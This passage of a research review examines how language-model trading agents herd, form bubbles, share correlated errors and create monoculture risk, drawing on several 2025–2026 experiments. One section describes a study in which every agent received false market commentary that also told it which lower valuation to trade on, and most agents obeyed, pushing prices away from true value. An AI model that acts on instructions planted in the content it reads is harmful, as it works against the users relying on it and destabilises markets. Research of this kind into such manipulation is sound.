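Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good signals and buying on bad ones. Llama 3 often bought or sold regardless of its signal, and in one round it would have bought at a price of 99 even on a bad signal. Nova Pro traded perfectly when the price moved slowly, but in the other two versions it mostly acted on only one of the two signals. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, did about as well as it had with white and blue. In the slow-moving market, the four models' average rate of following the signal fell from 97% to 51%.

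Hansen and Lee take this as evidence that the models have absorbed human associations from their training text. They expect people would also have trouble with the swapped colours, but nobody has tested that in this game. Trading screens in China usually show rising prices in red and falling ones in green, so the swap has a real counterpart. A similar problem could arise whenever familiar news has an unfamiliar meaning, for example when strong employment figures push shares down because investors expect higher interest rates.

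### From the laboratory to a real market

The experiment is good evidence of how these four models played this game, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying its results to trading agents today.

All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old, but the slides Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026 still report results for the same four. Claude 3.7 was less easily confused by labels, and newer models may be too. They may also be better at inferring information from other people's trades, which would make them herd more often, because herding is sometimes profitable. The results for these four show no sign of that yet, since Claude 3.7 ignored the other traders as consistently as Claude 3.5 did.

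The prompt may matter more than the model. It introduced the game as an experiment at University College London, which could encourage a model to treat it as a textbook exercise. Hansen and Lee found that changing the reward from nothing to a million pounds per unit of the game's currency had little effect, so the models were not responding to money as a person would. In the fast-moving market, the models followed their signals in 90% of decisions when told to act like a typical human, driven partly by greed and fear, but in only 59% when told to be a perfectly rational agent.

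The game also leaves out most of what has made real markets fragile. Each trader acts once and trades one unit. Nobody borrows, so nobody is forced to sell, and the market maker always trades at the posted price. Forced selling and disappearing liquidity did more damage than herding in August 2007 and the Flash Crash.

### Trading together without herding

Agents that never herd can still all make the same trade, if the information that each of them follows is the same.

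For example, suppose the asset is worth 100 and eight agents each decide at the opening price of 50, buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one. If the signals are independent, as in the experiment, each agent has a 30% chance of a bad signal, and the chance that all eight sell is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose all eight get the same signal, from one news report or one model's reading of it, and it is also right 70% of the time. The chance that all eight wrongly sell is now 30%, even though each agent is as accurate as before and none of them herds.

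With the swapped colours, the copies of Claude 3.5 all misread their signals in the same way, even though each acted on its own signal and didn't imitate the others. Their trades differed only because the experimenters had given them different signals. With a shared signal, every copy would have been on the wrong side of the market at once.

In the first version of their paper, Hansen and Lee suggested that AI might make traders' reactions more varied because the models rely on private information. This assumes the information stays private. In the experiment, the variety came from signals that a computer drew at random, not from the models. In the 2026 draft, Hansen and Lee add the opposite possibility, that using AI to interpret news may make traders' signals more alike and their trades more correlated. Which effect is larger depends on how much different models agree when they interpret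 the same news, which a game with randomly drawn signals can't measure.

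## Do language-model traders have human biases, and do their markets form bubbles?

Language-model traders show some human biases, and some of their markets form bubbles, in which the price climbs far above fundamental value and then usually crashes. But results differ enormously between models, and even between two studies of the same model. In Hansen and Lee's herding game, traders had to work out an asset's value from private signals. In most bubble experiments, traders can calculate the value, so it is hard to blame a price far from that value on uncertainty about what the asset is worth.

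### A share that everyone can value

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the classic design. People traded shares for 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every share paid the same random dividend, and everyone knew the odds. If the average dividend is 10 cents, a share is worth $1.50 with 15 payments left, $1.40 with 14 left, and nothing after the last one. Yet in 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose above this value and then crashed.

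When bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next, which suggests that people were buying in the hope of reselling at a profit. Williams and colleagues also found fewer bubbles among experienced traders. In *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, Porter and Smith reported that, in seven years of such experiments, only experience shared by the whole group had led people to trade at fundamental value.

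Two of the studies of language models use a simpler version, in which the value stays constant. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal odds, which averages 0.70. The experimenters buy back each share for 14 at the end. A share's value is 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, because 14 units of cash also earn 0.70 per period. Someone who pays 20 earns an average of only 3.5% per period in dividends and loses 6 if she still holds the share at the end, so she is relying on somebody else to pay more.

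In each period, traders submit orders and the software picks the price at which the most shares change hands. Nobody can borrow or sell short, so forced sales can't start a selling loop. People still produce large bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 markets with 342 people, in which the price averaged 31 and reached 102.

### Selling winners and expecting trends to continue

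*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) is the most detailed study of bias in these markets. It tested 14 models over 20 periods, usually with 20 copies of one model in each market. In every period, each agent explained its thinking, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead, placed its orders and kept notes for its next turn. The prompt described the agent as a rational, profit-maximising trader and stated that the share was always worth exactly 14.

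Ouyang and Sui report a pronounced disposition effect. An agent was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above the average price it had paid. Adjusting for the agents' price forecasts reduced the difference to 2 to 3 points.

The problem with this measure is that it treats the four starting shares as if the agent had bought them for 14, which is also their fundamental value. An agent that never bought another share is therefore in profit whenever the price is above 14, which is also when selling is sensible. The adjustment for forecasts helps, but a cautious agent might take a guaranteed profit whatever it expects others to pay later. A cleaner test would compare agents that face the same price but paid different amounts for their shares.

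The evidence for extrapolation is stronger. After the price rose 10% in one period, agents raised their forecasts of price growth over the next ten periods by 4 to 6 percentage points, although the share's underlying value hadn't changed. Price changes from four periods earlier had little effect on these forecasts.

Expecting a rise to continue can be reasonable. The agents earned a bonus for predicting the price, not the value, and a price can keep rising for a while if everyone else is chasing the trend. But when Henning and colleagues also asked for forecasts, five of their six models overestimated the price ten periods ahead, on average. GPT-3.5 overshot the most, by 8.6 units for a share worth 14.

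The agents also acted on their forecasts. One that expected the price to be 10% higher in the current period was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Earlier research found that private investors' portfolios respond only weakly to what they say they expect. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the agents differ because a program doesn't put off trading or forget to log in, and because a model's forecast becomes part of the text it reads before writing its order. The comparison is loose, since the investors were managing savings and the agents were playing a game. But if it holds, the same mistaken belief will do more damage in a machine than in a person, because the machine is more likely to act on it.

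### How large were the bubbles?

In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the price on average rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, with the most trading near the peak. This average hides very large differences between models. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14 in markets where all the traders were copies of one model. (It is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.)

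| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | less than 0.1 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | |
| People (average of 19 markets) | | 20.7 |

Six of the 14 models kept the price within about 0.6 of fundamental value. The two Llama models in the table are the same size but are at opposite ends of the range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with the worst model, prices strayed only about half as far as they did in human markets, although the human markets had more time to stray, with 30 periods rather than 20.

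Henning and colleagues found that most of their models priced the share much more accurately than people did. They ran three markets for each model. Prices stayed close to 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. In the GPT-3.5 markets, the price rose steadily and never came back down. Gemini 1.5 Pro sold the share for much less than it was worth.

Mixing models kept prices closer to fundamental value in some cases. Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies each of two models. When one of the two was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prices typically strayed by 1.6 units, compared with 4.3 when it traded only with copies of itself. But when one of the two was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prices strayed slightly further than when it traded only with copies of itself. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models into one market and ran it three times.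 The price stayed near 14 in two runs. A bubble formed in the third, but it peaked lower than bubbles among human traders usually do.

### One model, two results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded in both studies, and both mispriced the share about six times as badly in Ouyang and Sui's study as in the other. The studies may have used different versions of the models, since developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, but the experiments also differed, which could explain the gap too.

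The prompts don't obviously explain the gap. Ouyang and Sui told their agents what the share was worth, which should have made bubbles smaller. Henning and colleagues adapted the instructions they gave to people. They didn't state the fundamental value, but they explained that each share would turn into 14 units of cash at the end and warned more than once against paying more than that in the last periods. They also told agents that other traders might not always make good decisions.

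Memory is a more plausible reason. Ouyang and Sui's prompt showed an agent the last three prices, while Henning and colleagues supplied a longer record. After three rises in a row, an agent with the short record sees only a rising market. Henning and colleagues also limited orders to prices within 20% of the last one, which slows a bubble. But nobody has changed these features one at a time in a single model, so all of this is guesswork.

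### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Ouyang and Sui tested the effect of the prompt in their own market. They listed 20 ways of thinking that economists have linked to bubbles, such as following recent trends or believing that old rules no longer apply. For each, they wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it. They gave every agent in a market the same instruction. They don't state the unit of their results, but the figures look like average prices for the share worth 14. The figure was 16.96 without an added instruction.

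| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating instead of looking at value | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion (minding losses more than gains) | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Discouraging extrapolation removed about three quarters of the overpricing, but fewer than half of the 20 discouraging instructions made a clear difference. In the last two rows, encouraging a bias lowered the price. Encouraging loss aversion brought it closer to fundamental value than any other instruction in the table, while the drop from encouraging the disposition effect could be due to chance. A likely reason is that agents keen to lock in a profit, or afraid of a loss, sell when the price rises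 or refuse to buy. Some human biases can therefore limit a bubble, and a prompt that removed all of them might do less good than one that removed only extrapolation.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents, but this would be harder outside the laboratory. Their prompt against trend-following directs agents towards the fundamental value, which the experimenters had fixed at 14. Nobody knows the fundamental value of a real share that precisely, and an agent that trusts a wrong estimate could help keep the price wrong. An agent's owner would also be tempted to drop the instruction if following the trend made more money.

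### Good forecasters can join a bubble

Joining a bubble can indeed pay, as Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found in a different laboratory market. In theirs, six agents only forecast the price, and a formula turns their forecasts into the price for 50 periods. The interest rate is 5% and the average dividend is 3, so the asset is worth 60. The formula is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

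The price is 60 if all six agents forecast 60, and 98 if they all forecast 100, so a shared forecast of a high price nearly comes true. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. They know the dividend and the interest rate, but their instructions don't include the formula.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. In an earlier experiment with people, five of six groups produced one. When all six agents were copies of the same model, four of the 15 models tested produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did in 40% of runs. Three others (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven also had no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematic errors.

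Bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability. The weakest models tended to extend a price trend in a straight line, which isn't steep enough to create a bubble. The strongest worked out that the asset was worth 60. Those in between noticed that price rises were speeding up and forecast that they would speed up further. One of these, Qwen3-14B, has a reasoning step that can be switched off. It produced bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of 40 with it off. When the prompt encouraged it to look for accelerating trends with reasoning still off, it produced bubbles in about half of 40 runs.

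Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the models had formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods, then became turbulent. The price rose higher than it could have if both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have raised its forecast.

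To see why a good forecaster would do this, suppose five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60. The price is about 409. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 will earn nothing for as long as the bubble lasts. In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began at 60 and then switched to following the trend. They had different effects on the bubble:

| Forecasters | Periods from start of rise to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
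|---|---|---|
| Six people | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with fundamental value for a while, which slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts, which made the bubble rise and burst faster. It also earned more, averaging 536 points per period compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320. Its behavior is much like that of the rational speculators in De Long and colleagues' model, who push prices too high because trend-followers are present. The more profitable strategy made the market less stable, and testing Gemini-3-Flash on its own would not have shown this.

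Saxena and colleagues tried only one combination of six models, so their result doesn't show that every mixture is risky. Their agents also earn money for accurate forecasts and never buy anything, so they can't lose money by paying too much. A trader who thinks a price is too high can sell, and if enough traders do, the bubble ends. This may be partly why bubbles were so much larger in their experiment than in Ouyang and Sui's markets, where several models strayed by less than one unit.

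### Have the models read about the experiment?

These laboratory markets are well known, so a language model may have been trained on papers and textbooks that describe them. If it recognises the experiment, it might reproduce the bubble from those descriptions or recall the correct price instead of calculating it.

Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from and what its main result was. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash identified the original paper and its findings, and Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the main result. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes also mentioned the pricing formula, which was not in its instructions. None of these models reported that prices had reached nearly 1,000 in the bubbles, and most put the peak between 100 and 300. The smaller models identified neither the paper nor its findings.

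Recognition of the experiment doesn't explain the bubbles well. Qwen3-14B behaved more like people than any other model did, and it showed no sign of knowing the experiment. Among the models that knew it, o3 always formed bubbles and GPT-4.1 never did. The calm markets are harder to interpret because all three models that priced the asset correctly had shown some knowledge of the experiment. They are also among the most capable models in the study, so they may have calculated the asset's value of 60 without using that knowledge. A test with an unfamiliar design would separate the two explanations.

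Ouyang and Sui accept that their models' training data probably covered the 1988 experiment and the biases it is famous for. They argue that this matters little for financial stability, because a bias learned from a textbook moves prices just as much as any other. This is true if the model also shows the bias when trading real shares, but a model that recognises a classroom experiment might behave differently in a market it doesn't recognise.

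### Too patient to trade

A market of language models can also work badly without a bubble. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each of 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers has a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. The best outcome is six trades at about $2, which gives the group a total gain of $7.50 per round. Traders know only their own limit and the offers they see, but Smith's subjects got close to this outcome within five rounds. The models did worse. These are the results for the fifth round, averaged over ten runs for each model:

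| Traders | Trades | Typical gap from $2, as a share of $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Smith's subjects | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |

The smallest model gave the most efficient market, but Struski and colleagues warn against attributing this to size, since they compared only three models and didn't design the experiment to test it. Judging by the trading records, a more direct cause may be that agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely traded until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Each round ended after 300 turns, and by then many GPT-5.4 agents had not traded at all, so longer rounds might have produced more trades.

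GPT-5.4 held out for the last cent and lost deals worth far more. This doesn't look like panic or greed for a quick profit. In a real market, a trader like this would be little help to anyone who needed to sell quickly. So a study that looks only for known human biases can miss habits that people lack or have to a lesser degree.

### Bias without fatigue

The claim that machines lack human bias combines two ideas. The first is that a program doesn't get tired, stressed or distracted. A model has no cortisol, and its internal settings are the same for its last decision of the day as for its first, so it should avoid the kind of decline that Hirshleifer and colleagues measured in analysts. The second is that a program doesn't share people's mistaken beliefs and habits. This is often false for language-model traders, and fatigue isn't the cause. A model that predicts that a price rise will continue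 will predict it just as confidently in the first period as in the last.

Ouyang and Sui think the models picked up these habits from human writing. Hansen and Lee found that swapping colours led some models to treat good news as bad, which fits this explanation. But human text can't fully explain the habits, since all these models learned from it and several priced the share almost perfectly. Switching on Qwen3-14B's reasoning took it from never producing bubbles to always producing them, without changing what it had learned. Training on human text seems to teach a model both to calculate a share's value as a textbook would and to reason like a speculator, and the later training, the prompt and the other traders influence which it does.

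The disposition effect in particular may depend on the prompt, because Ouyang and Sui's prompt listed each agent's recent trades and the prices it had paid. An operator could easily remove that information, and comparing the same model with and without it would show whether the purchase price affects its decisions.

The models' learned biases may even do more harm because the models don't get tired. Tired or inattentive people often fail to act on their beliefs, while the models traded on theirs every period. People also trade better after going through a bubble together. The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets had three practice periods and their own notes, but a new copy of the model has no record of earlier crashes unless its operator supplies one.

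## How alike do learned agents act, and when is that dangerous?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, and the more capable ones seem to be the most alike. Shared mistakes distort prices, but agreement brings prices closer to fundamental value when the models are right.

### Errors that don't cancel

Take again a price that is the average of traders' estimates of a share's value, this time with *N* traders. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², so a typical error is σ. The average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To get the variance of the average error, add up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and divide by *N*²:

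variance of the average error = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Each trader's error can be split into a private part and a part that all traders share. As more traders join, averaging cancels more of the private error, but it never reduces the shared part.

The average of independent traders' errors has a variance of σ² divided by their number. A correlated group is therefore only as accurate as

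*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent traders, and this number approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. For example, suppose each estimate is typically off by $10 and the correlation is 0.4. With 10 traders, the price is typically off by $6.78. With 10,000 traders, it is still off by $6.33, although 10,000 independent traders would have brought the error down to 10 cents. The table shows how many independent traders a group is worth.

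| Correlation | 10 traders | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose 10,000 agents each mistakenly buy or sell about 100 shares. If their mistakes are independent, most of the orders offset one another, and the rest of the market typically absorbs a net order of about 10,000 shares. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, the net order is typically about 630,000 shares.

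The correlation is fixed in the formula, but in a real market it can jump, for instance when every agent reacts to the same headline. A low correlation measured in a quiet month is therefore weak evidence that the market is safe.

### The monoculture argument

The comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop, is older than language models. Computer-security researchers and critics of credit scoring had used it to warn about unusual shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) formalized the argument and showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

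In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluators or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms pick in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the next name on a list that may be wrong. Its own evaluators would have ranked the candidates independently and might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated.

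Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms does best by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Their proof requires conditions that hold in several standard models of ranking.

The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

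These results are a poor guide to how much damage a monoculture could do in a financial market, because a trade moves the price for everyone and can force others to sell, whereas hiring someone doesn't change how good the other candidates are. But traders, like employers, have an incentive to pick the most accurate model available, and each trader who does so makes the market more uniform without intending to. Hall expects markets to lose their diversity this way.

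### How often do models make the same mistake?

Most measurements of agreement use exam questions because these have known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, at least about double what their baselines predicted. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

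*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a group decision. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

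Two models can give the same wrong answer because they were trained similarly or because the mistake is easy for anyone to make. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models make the same mistake with how often other models make it. This correction matters when comparing a market of models with a market of people, since people may make the same easy mistakes.

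Forecasting is closer to trading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that people had forecast on Metaculus, a public site where forecasters' reputations are at stake. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

That contrast is probably too strong. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and Spiro's measure easily produces high correlations. For example, if two forecasters know nothing about the events and answer 50% to every question, their errors correlate perfectly, because both are 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to individual people's forecasts of these 568 events.

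Still, many of the shared errors were avoidable. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, though the users could follow the news while the models saw only the question and some background. Spiro found no sign that these users started adopting the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test could easily have missed a small effect.

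*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, each started with $100 and traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone, a difference well within the margin of error. A market of 40 copies was no more accurate.

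Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. But the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than on ordinary questions.

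*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) reports the only one of these measurements that uses share prices. McClellan asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to forecast the prices of nine shares and two index funds, from a day to a year ahead. The forecasts of every pair of models were positively correlated on average, often above 0.9. The least similar pair, Claude and Mistral, averaged 0.27. Forecasts were most alike for the next day and less alike for the next quarter, when Mistral's tended to move in the opposite direction from the other models'.

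McClellan warns that such agreement could make all the models signal a sale at once, but she doesn't show this. She compared the models' forecasts with each other and not with actual outcomes, so the models may have agreed because they were right. Each model also received the same previous price. If she correlated predicted prices, as her formula suggests, models that only repeated the previous price would have agreed perfectly, even though their forecasts gave no reason to trade.

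### Do better models trade more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly language models trade. Andrew Lo, one of the coauthors, had already looked at the question of similarity when he studied the quantitative funds' losses of August 2007. The researchers gave seven models 64 situations that varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to each situation five times, and the researchers averaged the responses.

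They then split each model's trades into two parts. The first was its response to the gap between a share's value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, buying because of that gap helps to correct the price. The second was its response to everything else, such as the trend or the analysts. The researchers estimated the first part, subtracted it, and calculated how closely the remainders matched for all 21 pairs of models.

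The more capable the two models were, the more alike their remainders were. This held whether the researchers measured capability by votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, or by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and a shared developer together explained 47% of the variation in similarity between pairs with Arena votes as the measure, and 58% with MMLU-Pro scores. A shared developer had no clear effect of its own.

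The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. According to the formula, averaging more models could never bring the variance below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remainders, so averaging any number of these models reduces the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones would.

This is the most direct evidence that language-model traders tend toward the same decisions, but the link with capability is less certain than it looks from the statistics. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so one unusual model affects six of them. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, and five responses per situation might not average that out. The random variation would make a weak model look less like the others even if it had the same underlying tendencies.

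A higher correlation doesn't necessarily make a market riskier, because the floor, ρσ², also depends on the size of the errors. Suppose weaker models are typically off by $10 with a correlation of 0.3, and better ones by $6 with a correlation of 0.6. A price set by many weaker models would be off by about $5.50, and one set by many better models by about $4.65, despite their higher correlation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities matter, but they show only that the correlation rises with capability, not that the floor does.

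The remainders also aren't all mistakes. If analysts know something that the stated value leaves out, traders have good reason to listen to them, and sensible traders will do so together.

The table compares the measurements, using the formula to work out how many independent traders even an unlimited number of agents would be worth.

| Group | Average correlation | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| People, range given by Spiro | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 10 |
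| Four small models from different developers (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Seven models' trades (Ross and colleagues) | about 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Three leading models of 2024 (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

These figures measure different things, so ranking them is of little use. In every case, the models received the same question and the same information. The agents that trade for Robinhood's customers have different owners, instructions and holdings, so their trades should be less alike than the models' answers were, but nobody has measured this in real accounts and published the result.

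### A market where the agents were right

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets to see how such similarity affects prices. Each market had one stock, whose value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. In each market, some of the traders were noise traders, and the rest were copies of a single language model that saw the price and an approximate value. The researchers ran every setup five times.

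The more noise traders the agents replaced, the closer the price stayed to the value. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the two was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it traded the fewest shares per dollar of mispricing.

This was an easy test, because the agents knew roughly what the share was worth and competed only with traders who acted at random. A one-line program that bought below the stated value and sold above it would also have improved the price. But the experiment shows that identical traders can be good for a market, since they all pushed the price towards the right value.

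In Henning and colleagues' bubble experiment, too, greater similarity went with more accurate prices. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), another version of that study, reports that the models' strategies varied less than people's, yet the people produced larger bubbles.

### The same market with false commentary

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight market comments in each round. In one version, the comments were vague and conflicting, and the agents still priced the share better than the noise traders. In the other, all eight described the stated value, which was correct, as 25 to 30% too high and included instructions to trade on a lower figure.

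When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, the agents should have bought. But an agent that believed the commentary would have put the value between $84 and $96, and sold. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. With the vague commentary, every order from all three models had moved the price towards the true value. With this commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did, so most of Sonnet's orders made the price worse.

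The noise traders did better because they ignored the commentary. They knew nothing about the share, but their mistakes were independent and mostly canceled out. The agents that replaced them all made the same mistake, so each one added to the total error.

The experiment partly measures obedience, because the commentary told the agents which valuation to use as well as giving them false information, much as Hansen and Lee's prompt told their models when to follow the herd. The result is therefore not a forecast of how agents would respond to a false news story. All eight comments agreed, and they continued for all 100 rounds. In a real market, somebody who knew the true value would probably have bought the cheap shares, but here the only other traders acted at random. The researchers ran each setup only three times, though an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

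The experiment also doesn't test the claim in the paper's title. The false commentary would have misled a market of weak models too if they followed instructions, and the researchers didn't compare models across a wide range of strength. They changed the share of traders that were agents but not the number of agents, so they couldn't check that the error stops shrinking as the formula predicts. They say this number still needs to be tested.

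### Would a mix of models help?

Ross and colleagues' appendix divides the part of a trade that doesn't respond to mispricing into three components: one shared by all copies of a model, one shared by all agents, and one unique to each agent. Mixing models reduces only the effect of the first. If these components accounted for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, copies of one model would have a correlation of 0.5 and be equivalent to at most two independent traders. If every agent used a different model, the correlation would be 0.2 and the limit would rise to five.

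In the simulated market, the common component of the agents' behavior came mainly from their finances. They all started with the same cash and shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time, and using different models would not have changed that.

Begin and colleagues found a limited benefit from mixing models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different developers, so mixing raises the worth of ten agents from 1.4 independent forecasters to 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation almost as much, to 0.44, without making the market less accurate. An operator could assign these roles by changing a few sentences in the prompt.

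Agents can also differ in what they read. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tests this by giving trading agents identical market data, preventing them from communicating, and varying how many background documents they share. Sharing documents led the agents to trade together. Wang and Saxena cite a similar finding by Apte that shared prompts concentrated the agents' trades. So if two brokers buy the same news feed, their customers may all sell at once even if the brokers use different models.

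How agents learn also affects how alike they act. *Ex Machina* simulates mutual fund investors who must decide whether to withdraw their money early, when each withdrawal makes waiting more costly for the rest. Agents trained with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, settled on the same behavior and withdrew early too often, which made the fund more fragile. Language models had more varied beliefs and acted more as economic theory predicts. The Q-learning agents were not trained on a shared body of human text, so agents can also become alike by learning from the same situation.

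### Telling a good agreement from a bad one

Agreement between agents helps a market when their shared view is right and harms it when the view is wrong, and the currency programs on EBS showed both effects. But agreement is poor evidence that the view is right. An investor might feel reassured by getting recommendations to sell a share from three models. If the models' errors were independent, averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error by 42%. At the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured, averaging reduces it by only 8%. An investor who trades more when the models agree will therefore also trade more when they are all wrong.

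Acting alike is least dangerous when traders can quickly check whether a price is wrong. For example, they can compare three exchange rates to see whether one is out of line, and a program that miscalculates loses money at once. But a report that a company has hidden its debts might take days to confirm or disprove. Until then, agents that treat the report as true can keep selling, and they may take the falling price as confirmation.

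## Can many agents selling at once cause or deepen a crash?

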